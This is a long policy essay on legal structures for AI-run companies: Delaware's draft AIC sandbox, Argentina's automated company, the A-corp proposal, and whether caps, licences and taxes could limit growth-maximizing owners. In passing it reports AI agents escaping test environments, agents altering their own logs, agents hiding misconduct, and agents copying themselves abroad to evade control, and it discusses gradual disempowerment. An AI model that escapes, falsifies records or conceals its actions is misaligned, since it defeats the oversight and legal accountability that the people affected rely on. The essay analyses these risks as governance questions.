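| | Special charter of the 1820s | Delaware's draft AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The legislature, by passing an act | A committee of officials and appointees |
| Who manages the company | Human directors | An AI agent |
| Owners | Any number of shareholders | One member |
| Purpose | Usually one line of business | Any lawful business except banking, as described in the application |
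| Capital | Usually an exact figure or a range | A minimum and no maximum |
| Duration | Often a fixed term of years | A test of up to 24 months, though the company itself has "perpetual duration" |
| Power to change the rules later | Only if the state had reserved it | Reserved |
| How the state ends it early | Usually a court case | An order from the secretary of state, or a court case |

The committee could attach conditions to its approval, including a limit on a particular company's size, but the draft doesn't require such a limit or suggest that size is a concern. An AIC could keep all its profits and grow as large as its business allowed.

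The draft also slightly restricts ownership chains. One AIC may not be the member of another, which rules out the simplest pyramid of holding companies. However, a single firm could apply to form several AICs, and an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC.

A shop like Andon Market could not sell to the public under the draft's current wording. An AIC may run its test only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft does not count individuals as entities. Every customer would therefore have to be a business or other organisation. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, when the test ends and where to complain. It would also have to disclose that it has a liability shield and that Delaware does not endorse it.

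### Capital and the owner's liability

The secretary of state would set the minimum capital. An AIC would need at least that much in cash or securities it could quickly turn into cash, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than the minimum. It would also need enough capital for its line of business and the ability to pay its debts on time. It could not pay its owner anything that would leave it below these standards.

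This protects creditors, as the minimums in some nineteenth-century general laws did. Delaware's rule would not have reassured a legislator in the 1820s who worried about the size of corporations.

The draft is less clear about what the owner owes if the company can't pay its debts. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $300,000 of assets and no debts. Its AI agent carelessly destroys a client's records, and a court awards the client $5 million. In an ordinary LLC, the owner would usually lose only the $300,000.

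The draft has the same general rule, that the company's debts are its own. But it also requires the owner to keep adding capital so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce this duty. The AIC now needs more than $5.1 million of assets (the award plus the minimum), so on a literal reading the owner must put in about $4.8 million, which would leave the owner very little protection from the company's debts.

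The drafters probably did not intend this. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield was the incentive for companies to take part. A court might decide that the owner only has to fund the company properly before anything goes wrong. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence in the bill, and they should, because most of the argument over the bill is about who pays.

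Even if the company had enough capital, its owner would be personally liable if he used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if he let it do business that he knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

### The return of the purpose clause

Each AIC would file a "reasonably detailed" statement of its purpose and have power to act only within that purpose. Making the owner liable when the company goes beyond it is a better penalty than the old ultra vires rule, which often hurt an innocent supplier or customer. But the draft also presumes that outsiders know everything in the company's public filings, and it does not settle whether a contract outside the stated purpose is valid. A supplier might therefore lose its contract, as the contractor Riche lost his Belgian railway contract in 1875.

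The owner could amend the statement of purpose at any time by filing a certificate, so on its own the statement would be as weak as most modern purpose clauses. But the secretary of state could also suspend an AIC for going outside the application that the committee approved, and the owner could not change that application alone.

Enforcement would be much quicker than it was in the nineteenth century. The secretary could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the rules or was about to. The owner could appeal to the committee, which the secretary chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal. A creditor, the attorney general or the secretary could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve the company.

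Under the draft, an AI agent is presumed to know any fact it holds or can work out, and to intend the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. Without rules like these, a company with no human managers could argue that nobody there had intended anything.

The sandbox would last 30 months, so a company that entered after the first six months could not finish a full 24-month test. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. An owner would have to stop offering the tested service when the test ended, but the draft does not automatically dissolve the company. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, hopes to make the AIC a permanent part of state law if the tests go well.

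### The case for the draft and against it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and AI-run commerce would move offshore, out of reach of any court. If the AI agent works through a registered company, an injured person at least has someone to sue and some money to collect. They also want legislators to have evidence before writing permanent rules.

Their argument is strongest against software that nobody admits to owning and weaker for businesses that could use an LLC, since an injured person can already sue an LLC. In WHYY's *Not putting brakes on*, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-governed companies could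 cause. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason for it.

The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) adds an objection about deterrence. Human managers behave partly because they could lose their jobs, their reputations or their freedom, and partly because they have a conscience. A fine on the company does not replace all of this. Fasken also asks how officials can trust a company's logs if the AI agent is able to alter them. This is a serious problem for the draft, which makes the agent record its own actions. (Fasken describes the sandbox as requiring limits encoded in each AI agent before launch. The June draft contains no such rule, though applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down.)

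AI agents escaped from several test environments in 2026, which made some legislators nervous about sandboxes. State Senator Stephanie Hansen told WHYY that the incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, replied that those were technical sandboxes, meaning sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware was proposing a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but Delaware would still depend on each owner's technical controls, because a legal order to stop an agent works only if someone can stop it.

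The draft also gives a lot of power to officials with reasons to want the programme to succeed. Patibanda-Sanchez promotes the AIC, and she would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and decide when to suspend a test. Taxes and fees from companies already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, more than $2 billion a year, and she said in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so Delaware, unlike New York with the Manhattan Company, would have only a tiny financial interest in any single AIC but a large one in attracting thousands of them.

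Outsiders would struggle to check how well the officials were doing. The records that companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and only the final report on the programme would be compulsory. At an earlier meeting, Callahan described the sandbox as involving regulators and the public "from the start", according to Government Technology.

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, raised both complaints in a letter to Governor Matt Meyer, which TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) dates to October 26. Comer wrote that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also feared regulatory capture, with businesses shaping their own regulations to keep out competitors. He asked for documents going back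 to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by November 9, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

Norm Ai, Nay's company, leads the private side of the partnership that is developing the AIC. Delaware's Department of State would not tell WHYY whether the state was paying the company. Norm Ai sells software that encodes laws for AI systems, so it could gain from a system in which AI-run firms have to prove that they follow the law, though none of this shows that it has captured anyone.

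Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, supports the proposal and thinks the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" given how many companies it charters. New Jersey's politicians reasoned similarly in the 1890s, and other places could respond as Delaware did then. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban urged governors to let anyone incorporate with an AI agent and a digital currency, predicting that the first state to do so would make "a killing", and Governor Meyer replied that he was on it.

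Nobody had introduced the draft as a bill by November 19, 2026, when Quinn wrote. Its cover page names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on July 1, 2026, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). Fasken expected the legislature to take up the draft after returning in January 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for a new tax or licence fee.

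### Argentina's automated company

In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". In the *Financial Times* he described companies without human employees, whose AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that giving AI so much power could make companies less accountable.

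The bill itself is more cautious. According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, it would create an "automated company", which must have a human administrator to oversee its operations. Other companies could also use AI to make management decisions, but their administrators would remain responsible for supervising the results. The company would be liable for damage caused by its AI systems. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said automated companies already existed in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

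Reports differ on how much the bill changes ownership. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional, which would bring the bill closer to Bayern's ownerless company. But it agrees that the bill makes a human answerable. In that respect the Argentine bill is stricter than Delaware's draft, which requires an owner but no human manager.

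A human administrator gives courts someone to hold responsible, but he may have little real control. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, he can read only a few of them. His main value may be that he can be punished, which gives him a reason to install good controls or refuse the job.

The bill is part of a wider reform of company law and was before Argentina's Congress in early July. The presidential spokesperson's office said the aim was to attract automated companies, though no company had yet committed to invest because of the bill. A corporate lawyer in Buenos Aires province had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs. Cunningham, who supports Delaware's plan to do without human managers, said it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely".

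### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start from a different problem, working out whose AI did something. Suppose an AI agent makes 17 copies of itself and hires agents from other companies to help, and one of them breaks into a computer network. The agents may have vanished by the time anyone investigates. A court needs to know which human was behind the agent, and Arbel and colleagues call this link between agent and human thin identity. They also want the law to be able to treat a group of AI agents with the same goals as a single actor and punish it, which requires what they call thick identity.

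Their answer is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would have three further features:

- Its human owners' names would be disclosed, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.
- It would have a secret digital key. An AI manager holding the key could act for the company and could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100.
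- Anyone dealing with an agent could check its permission electronically. If an agent acted under the A-corp's identity, the law would always treat the act as the company's own.

The third feature would stop an A-corp from using ultra vires to escape responsibility, as the Ashbury company did. Its owners would normally have limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form. Arbel and colleagues are open to removing this protection if experience shows that owners should bear more of the cost. They also think governments may eventually have to require anyone who deploys a capable AI agent to use an A-corp.

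The A-corp proposal relies on the prospect of losing money to keep AI managers in line. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so an agent that controls a company's assets has a reason to avoid fines and to keep those assets away from agents with other goals. Badly governed A-corps would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would behave like single actors that respond to the law.

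This argument depends on fines being large enough and on someone detecting the harm. An agent that can hide what it does, or can make more from breaking the law than it expects to pay in fines, has no reason to obey it. The argument matters less for AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, because the law can influence them by penalising the owners, as long as the owners can be made to pay more than they have invested.

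Disclosed ownership and digital keys would help a government enforce limits on AI-run firms, because it could see which companies belonged to the same person. But the A-corp has no limit on size, and the companies best at keeping and using resources would survive. That is more reassuring about reckless agents than about how much a single owner might accumulate.

Other scholars want to keep AI systems out of company management. In 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, saying they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also feared that such companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to things every AI-run company needs, such as American customers and computing power. A ban would need the same controls, since a company refused a charter in one state could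 otherwise get one in another.

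## Would charter limits bind AI-run firms

Suppose AI systems do what their owners tell them. Most owners spend much of what they earn, but a few reinvest almost everything, and their firms make up more of the economy each year. The majority wants to restrain these few while it still has the votes. Could it do so with the old charter limits on a company's duration, size and purpose?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider version of this worry. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work. States need citizens to staff the economy, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI systems did most of the work, a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens, and firms could spend their growing profits on influencing policy. The paper warns that people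 in general could lose power to AI systems even if each system followed its designers' intentions. The case here is narrower, because the owners stay in control and only other people lose influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the most ambitious owners might never get far ahead, and the majority would have more time to act.

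Nobody seems to have tested the nineteenth-century limits against AI-run firms. The calculations below are therefore illustrations, and the judgments about each limit are inferences from the historical record, except where a named author makes the argument.

### A 20-year term and compound growth

A firm that reinvests all its profits and grows at an annual rate g will be (1 + g)²⁰ times its original size when a 20-year charter expires, a multiple that is very sensitive to g.

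| Annual growth | Size after 20 years | Time to grow as much as the 5% firm does in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 20 years |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 10 years |
| 30% | 190 times | 3.7 years |
| 100% | About 1 million times | 1.4 years |

A firm that starts with $100 million would have about $265 million after 20 years if it grew 5 percent a year, and $19 billion if it grew 30 percent a year. To review the faster firm when it reached $265 million, a legislature would have to set a charter term of less than four years. A term that short would also discourage useful projects that take longer to pay for themselves, such as the bridge company's second span.

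Some firms have grown faster than 30 percent a year. Ford's assets grew by about 74 percent a year between 1903 and 1916, counting from the $100,000 that its founders put in. But Ford started small, and large firms usually slow down as they run out of customers, skilled staff and good investments. AI might ease the shortage of skilled staff, because a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training, as Kulveit and colleagues note. Even so, growing 30 percent a year for twenty years would be an extreme case.

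A charter's expiry also restrains the company more than its owner. When the first national bank closed, its shareholders recovered about 38 percent less than their shares had once sold for. If closure cost an AI-run firm's owner the same proportion, he would need almost ten years to make up the loss at 5 percent growth but less than two at 30 percent. He might lose much less, because he could copy the AI managers, with everything they had learned, into a successor company on the day the old one closed. A limited charter term would bind him only if the law also stopped him from starting again with the same assets.

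### One hundred companies with one owner

Capital caps have a similar weakness. Under a ceiling of $100 million per company, an owner with $10 billion needs 100 companies. In the nineteenth century, the owner would have had to hire and supervise managers and bookkeepers for each one. Copies of one AI system could do most of this work and share information with each other.

The legal costs would be small relative to his assets. If each company paid $1,000 a year, the fee in Delaware's draft for AI-run companies, the total would be $100,000, or 0.001 percent. Even if the law required a different human director for every company, at $100,000 a year each, the directors would cost him 0.1 percent a year.

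A ban on holding companies would not help much. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, argues that corporations can expand quickly because states let them own one another, and calls capital that owns other capital "recursive capital". Under a ban, an owner could no longer use a pyramid of companies to control a business with other people's money. But someone who can afford all the shares could still hold them directly, and a sole owner would not face the shareholder conflicts that could divide sister companies.

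The cap therefore has to follow the owner. A legislature could require every company to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and then add up the assets of all the companies linked to each person. Three details would matter a great deal:

- The law should count the whole of a company's assets against anyone who controls it. If it counted only his share, an owner could control almost $200 million under a $100 million limit by holding just over half of each company, and almost $400 million by adding a layer of holding companies.
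- Control should include the power to instruct a company's AI managers. Otherwise 100 friends could each own a company on paper while one man's AI systems ran them all, much as Standard Oil's nine trustees ran 40 companies.
- The limit should cover property outside companies. An owner who sold $9.9 billion of shares to get under the ceiling would have $9.9 billion in cash, with which he could buy land and computers in his own name.

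Under the third rule, he could get below the ceiling only by spending the excess, giving it away or paying it in tax. The measure would then be more a limit on personal wealth than a charter limit, though the government would still need company records to enforce it.

Those records have often been poor. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation services in 181 countries. They concluded that almost half of the services did not ask for proper identification and that 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. LoPucki also filed a corporation's 2016 annual report in Delaware without naming a director. The state took his payment and listed the company as in good standing.

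When LoPucki wrote, Congress was considering a bill to make companies disclose their beneficial owners, and he cited an estimate that an earlier version had a 1 percent chance of passing. A version became law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. So Congress was more willing to act than LoPucki expected, but the disclosure rule no longer covers most of the companies an American cap would need to reach.

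Arbel and colleagues suggest a stronger way to enforce disclosure. Their A-corp proposal would tie every AI-run company to named human owners. Businesses that dealt with an unregistered AI agent could share liability for what it did, and the agent could lose access to banks and payment systems. These penalties are meant to help courts find whoever is responsible for harm, but a government could also use the ownership records to add up one person's holdings.

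An owner might still hide behind nominees, people who hold shares for him in secret. This has always been risky, because a nominee who legally owns a $100 million company may decide to keep it. A legislature could increase the risk by making secret agreements between owners and nominees unenforceable. But if the company's AI managers answered to the real owner and held all its passwords, a nominee would find it much harder to take the company or its assets.

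### What the cap should count

An owner-level cap could still fail if it counted the wrong thing.

| Measure | What it would catch | How an owner could stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at par value | Money the company raised by selling shares | Keep the profits in the business, as Ford did |
| Total assets | Buildings, machines, cash and other property | Rent equipment, or record software at far less than it is worth |
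| Revenue | Sales to outsiders | Build things for his own use |
| Computing power | The chips that run his AI systems | Use more efficient software, or rent chips abroad |

Stock is the worst measure, since a firm that reinvests everything never needs to sell a share. Revenue works better for an ordinary business, because the seller's records can be checked against its customers'. But it would miss the owner who worries the majority most, one whose factories make robots that build more factories. He could grow for years with few outside sales, and he could merge his companies so that sales between them no longer count as revenue.

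Computing power is an attractive target for a charter limit because AI managers cannot work without it and data centres are hard to hide. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) cites research by Heim and colleagues on how governments can use computing infrastructure as a regulatory tool. A limit on the number of chips would loosen as chips improved. A limit on operations per second would avoid that problem, but it would still loosen as software did more with each operation. It would also leave land, mines and factories unrestricted.

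Total assets seem the best main measure, with a separate limit on computing power that includes rented chips. Officials would need to value assets regularly, and owners would dispute the valuations.

Even this combination can fail to limit power that does not depend on owning much. Watson argues that the largest technology platforms are powerful partly because they set the rules of markets in which other businesses have to trade. A small company that ran an essential marketplace could have a lot of influence despite owning few assets.

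### Purpose clauses and the person who enforces them

Brensing, who runs a project on legal rights for advanced AI, proposes a modern version of the purpose clause. An AI system would run an operating company from day to day. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company, bear ultimate liability and be able to veto its decisions or shut it down.

The operating company's articles would bar it from weapons work and from violating human rights. Half of its net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of AI systems. It could keep the other half to expand. It would publish quarterly reports and undergo annual outside audits. If it broke criminal law or persistently strayed from its purpose without justification, the AI system would lose its autonomy and the holding company would take over.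 Brensing says a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

Brensing wants to make someone answerable for decisions that AI systems take, and to help people and AI systems cooperate. His scheme is not designed to restrain owners, and it has an obvious gap if used for that purpose. Whoever controls the holding company would have to enforce the purpose clause, but would gain from ignoring it if they wanted growth above all. Outside auditors could report a breach, but Brensing relies heavily on the resulting damage to the company's reputation, and a firm that sold computer parts to other firms might not lose many customers as a result.

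The rule on profits could constrain a firm more than the list of forbidden activities. If a company earned 30 percent a year on its assets and gave half away, it would grow by 15 percent a year and be 16 times its original size after 20 years, instead of 190 times. Forcing it to pay dividends would not have this effect, because a sole owner would get the money back. The recipients of the donated profits would have to be independent of the owner, or he could send the "research" money to a laboratory that worked for his other companies.

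A growth-maximizing owner could also get around a narrow purpose clause by forming a separate company for each line of business. To keep the owner out of banking, for example, the law would have to apply to every company the owner controlled, as the US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 did for the groups it covered.

AI managers might make purpose clauses easier to enforce. Brensing cites a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design AI agents with a duty to refuse unlawful instructions. If the Manhattan Company had had such a manager and a tighter charter, the manager might have refused to open a bank, even on Aaron Burr's orders. It would have enforced the charter better than a shareholder who expected to profit from the bank. But such managers would not always obey their owners, and the state would need a way to check that an owner had not replaced them with AI systems that did.

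Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already tried to bind themselves to a public purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, looks at how they gave their boards unusual protection from shareholders. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, whose investors had agreed to profit caps of up to 100 times their investment. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Within days the board rehired Altman, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

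The chapter calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they stood to gain enormously from future profits and the company could not operate without them. It acknowledges that outsiders may never fully understand what happened. Some employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had handled the matter badly, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that equity undid the mission. OpenAI later justified its move to a more ordinary for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped profits could not cover its research costs.

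Anthropic set up a trust with the right to elect a majority of the company's board. The company's legal advisers say that the company or large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. According to the chapter, shareholders would probably never sue trustees for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy.

A firm run entirely by AI systems would have no employees who could threaten to leave. Its owner could therefore keep to a public mission more easily if he wanted to, but no employees would object if he didn't. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not rely on private arrangements. That seems right, particularly for growth-maximizing owners, who would never volunteer for such arrangements.

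### Doing without a corporation

A rich owner might avoid charter limits by not having a charter. Unlike the 100 subscribers to the toll bridge, someone with $10 billion can pay for everything himself, and he has no partners who might die or leave. Stephen Girard ran his Philadelphia bank this way, and a modern owner using AI would not need to trust a large staff.

What he would miss most is limited liability. Suppose he owns 100 businesses, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing an accident so serious that the damages exceed his entire fortune. The chance of at least one such accident in 20 years is

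1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

If he owned the businesses personally, he would probably be bankrupt within the 20 years, whereas if each were a separate company, he could expect to lose about two and keep the rest. The accident rate is invented, but anyone who plans to compound his wealth for decades has a strong reason to avoid even a small annual risk of losing all of it.

He could replace some of this protection with contracts and trusts, as unchartered companies once did, but contracts would not protect him from claims by injured strangers. Insurance could cover some accidents, though probably not one that cost $10 billion. Incorporation would therefore still be valuable to him, at least in a business that could do serious harm.

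This gives the state something to bargain with. Watson argues that because states create corporations and grant their privileges, a state that adds conditions is redefining a privilege rather than intruding on private property. She suggests states could license the largest platform companies and attach conditions to their continued operation.

She also suggests restricting limited liability to creditors who had a chance to negotiate with the company, so accident victims could pursue the shareholders. As ways to restrain growth, these two ideas partly conflict, because an owner who was personally liable for accidents would gain much less from incorporating and have less reason to accept its conditions. Personal liability would make the owner of a dangerous business more careful, but it would do little to slow a business that grew safely.

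### Charters from somewhere else

The bargain also fails if an owner can get the same privileges from another government without the conditions, and LoPucki thinks owners usually can. He is writing about "algorithmic entities", companies with no human controllers, but most of his argument applies equally to human owners who want to escape restrictions.

His reason is that governments compete for charters. A company can choose the one that imposes the fewest restrictions, so a legislature that tightened its own law would lose business and achieve little.

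One of his examples is Denmark's rule that companies have a minimum amount of share capital. The owners of one business avoided the rule by forming their company in Britain, where it did no business, and registering a branch in Denmark, where it planned to do all of it. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse the registration.

A company can also change jurisdictions after it has incorporated, without moving any machines. It can set up a second company elsewhere, sell its assets to that company and dissolve itself. LoPucki notes that the sale may not appear in any public record.

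He says that governments would need to regulate advanced AI directly, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace international payments in real time to prevent or control algorithmic entities. He expects these changes to be difficult or impossible to make soon enough.

This is too pessimistic for large firms with human owners. LoPucki says that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for doing business there, but he thinks these powers would do little against an algorithm that can copy itself abroad and conceal what it is. A $10 billion business with data centres, factories and thousands of customers is much easier to find, and its owner has more to lose by leaving. Federal antitrust law applied to the Northern Securities railroad combination despite its New Jersey charter.

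LoPucki's argument is therefore strong against limits that exist only in a charter, and weaker against a national law that applies to everyone who owns property or sells goods in the country. Such a law would work best in a large market that firms cannot do without. It would not reach an owner who kept all his assets in a permissive country and needed few customers elsewhere. Other governments could restrain him only by controlling something he had to import, such as advanced chips.

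### Taxes, licences and conduct rules

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps would lead to an oligarchy or to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They reply, "Compared to what?" They argue that the gains from automation will go to somebody, and that without A-corps there is a good chance they will go to the few companies that develop AI. If registered A-corps earned the money instead, governments could tax it and share it out, for example through a universal basic income. People would also keep the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to require licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthy behaviour.

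Taxation would restrain a growth-maximizing owner only at rates far above those most people have in mind. To cut the growth of his assets from 30 percent a year to 5 percent, a government would have to take about 19 percent of them every year (1.30 × 0.81 ≈ 1.05). With a 2 percent tax, they would still grow at 27 percent. A government that came to depend on the revenue might also hesitate to shrink the firms that paid it, as New Jersey hesitated to offend the companies it chartered.

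Kulveit and colleagues would probably be less confident about the vote, because they expect economic power to shape both policy and public opinion. Laws such as Montana's I-194 restrict what companies can spend on elections, but an owner can still spend his own money.

Conduct rules, such as antitrust and safety laws, work well against an owner who fixes prices or endangers the public, but they would do little to restrain one who expanded a firm by reinvesting its profits.

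Under a licensing system, an owner would need permission before his assets passed a certain size. Suppose anyone may control up to $100 million of assets, and the limit doubles after every five years with a clean record. An owner's assets could then grow by about 15 percent a year on average, reaching $1.6 billion after 20 years. If the licence belonged to the owner instead of the company, he could not avoid it by forming more companies or by operating without one.

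A clean record is a good test of whether an owner's AI systems are safe, but requiring one would not cap his wealth, because an owner who obeyed every law would qualify for every increase. If most voters object to one person holding so much wealth, they need a final ceiling or a tax that rises with wealth, regardless of how well he behaves.

Licences would also give officials something valuable to hand out, as bank charters did in New York. Legislators could reduce this danger by writing the thresholds into a statute and applying the same formula to everyone. They should pass it early, because an owner whose money grows by 30 percent a year would have about 14 times as much to oppose it with after ten years.
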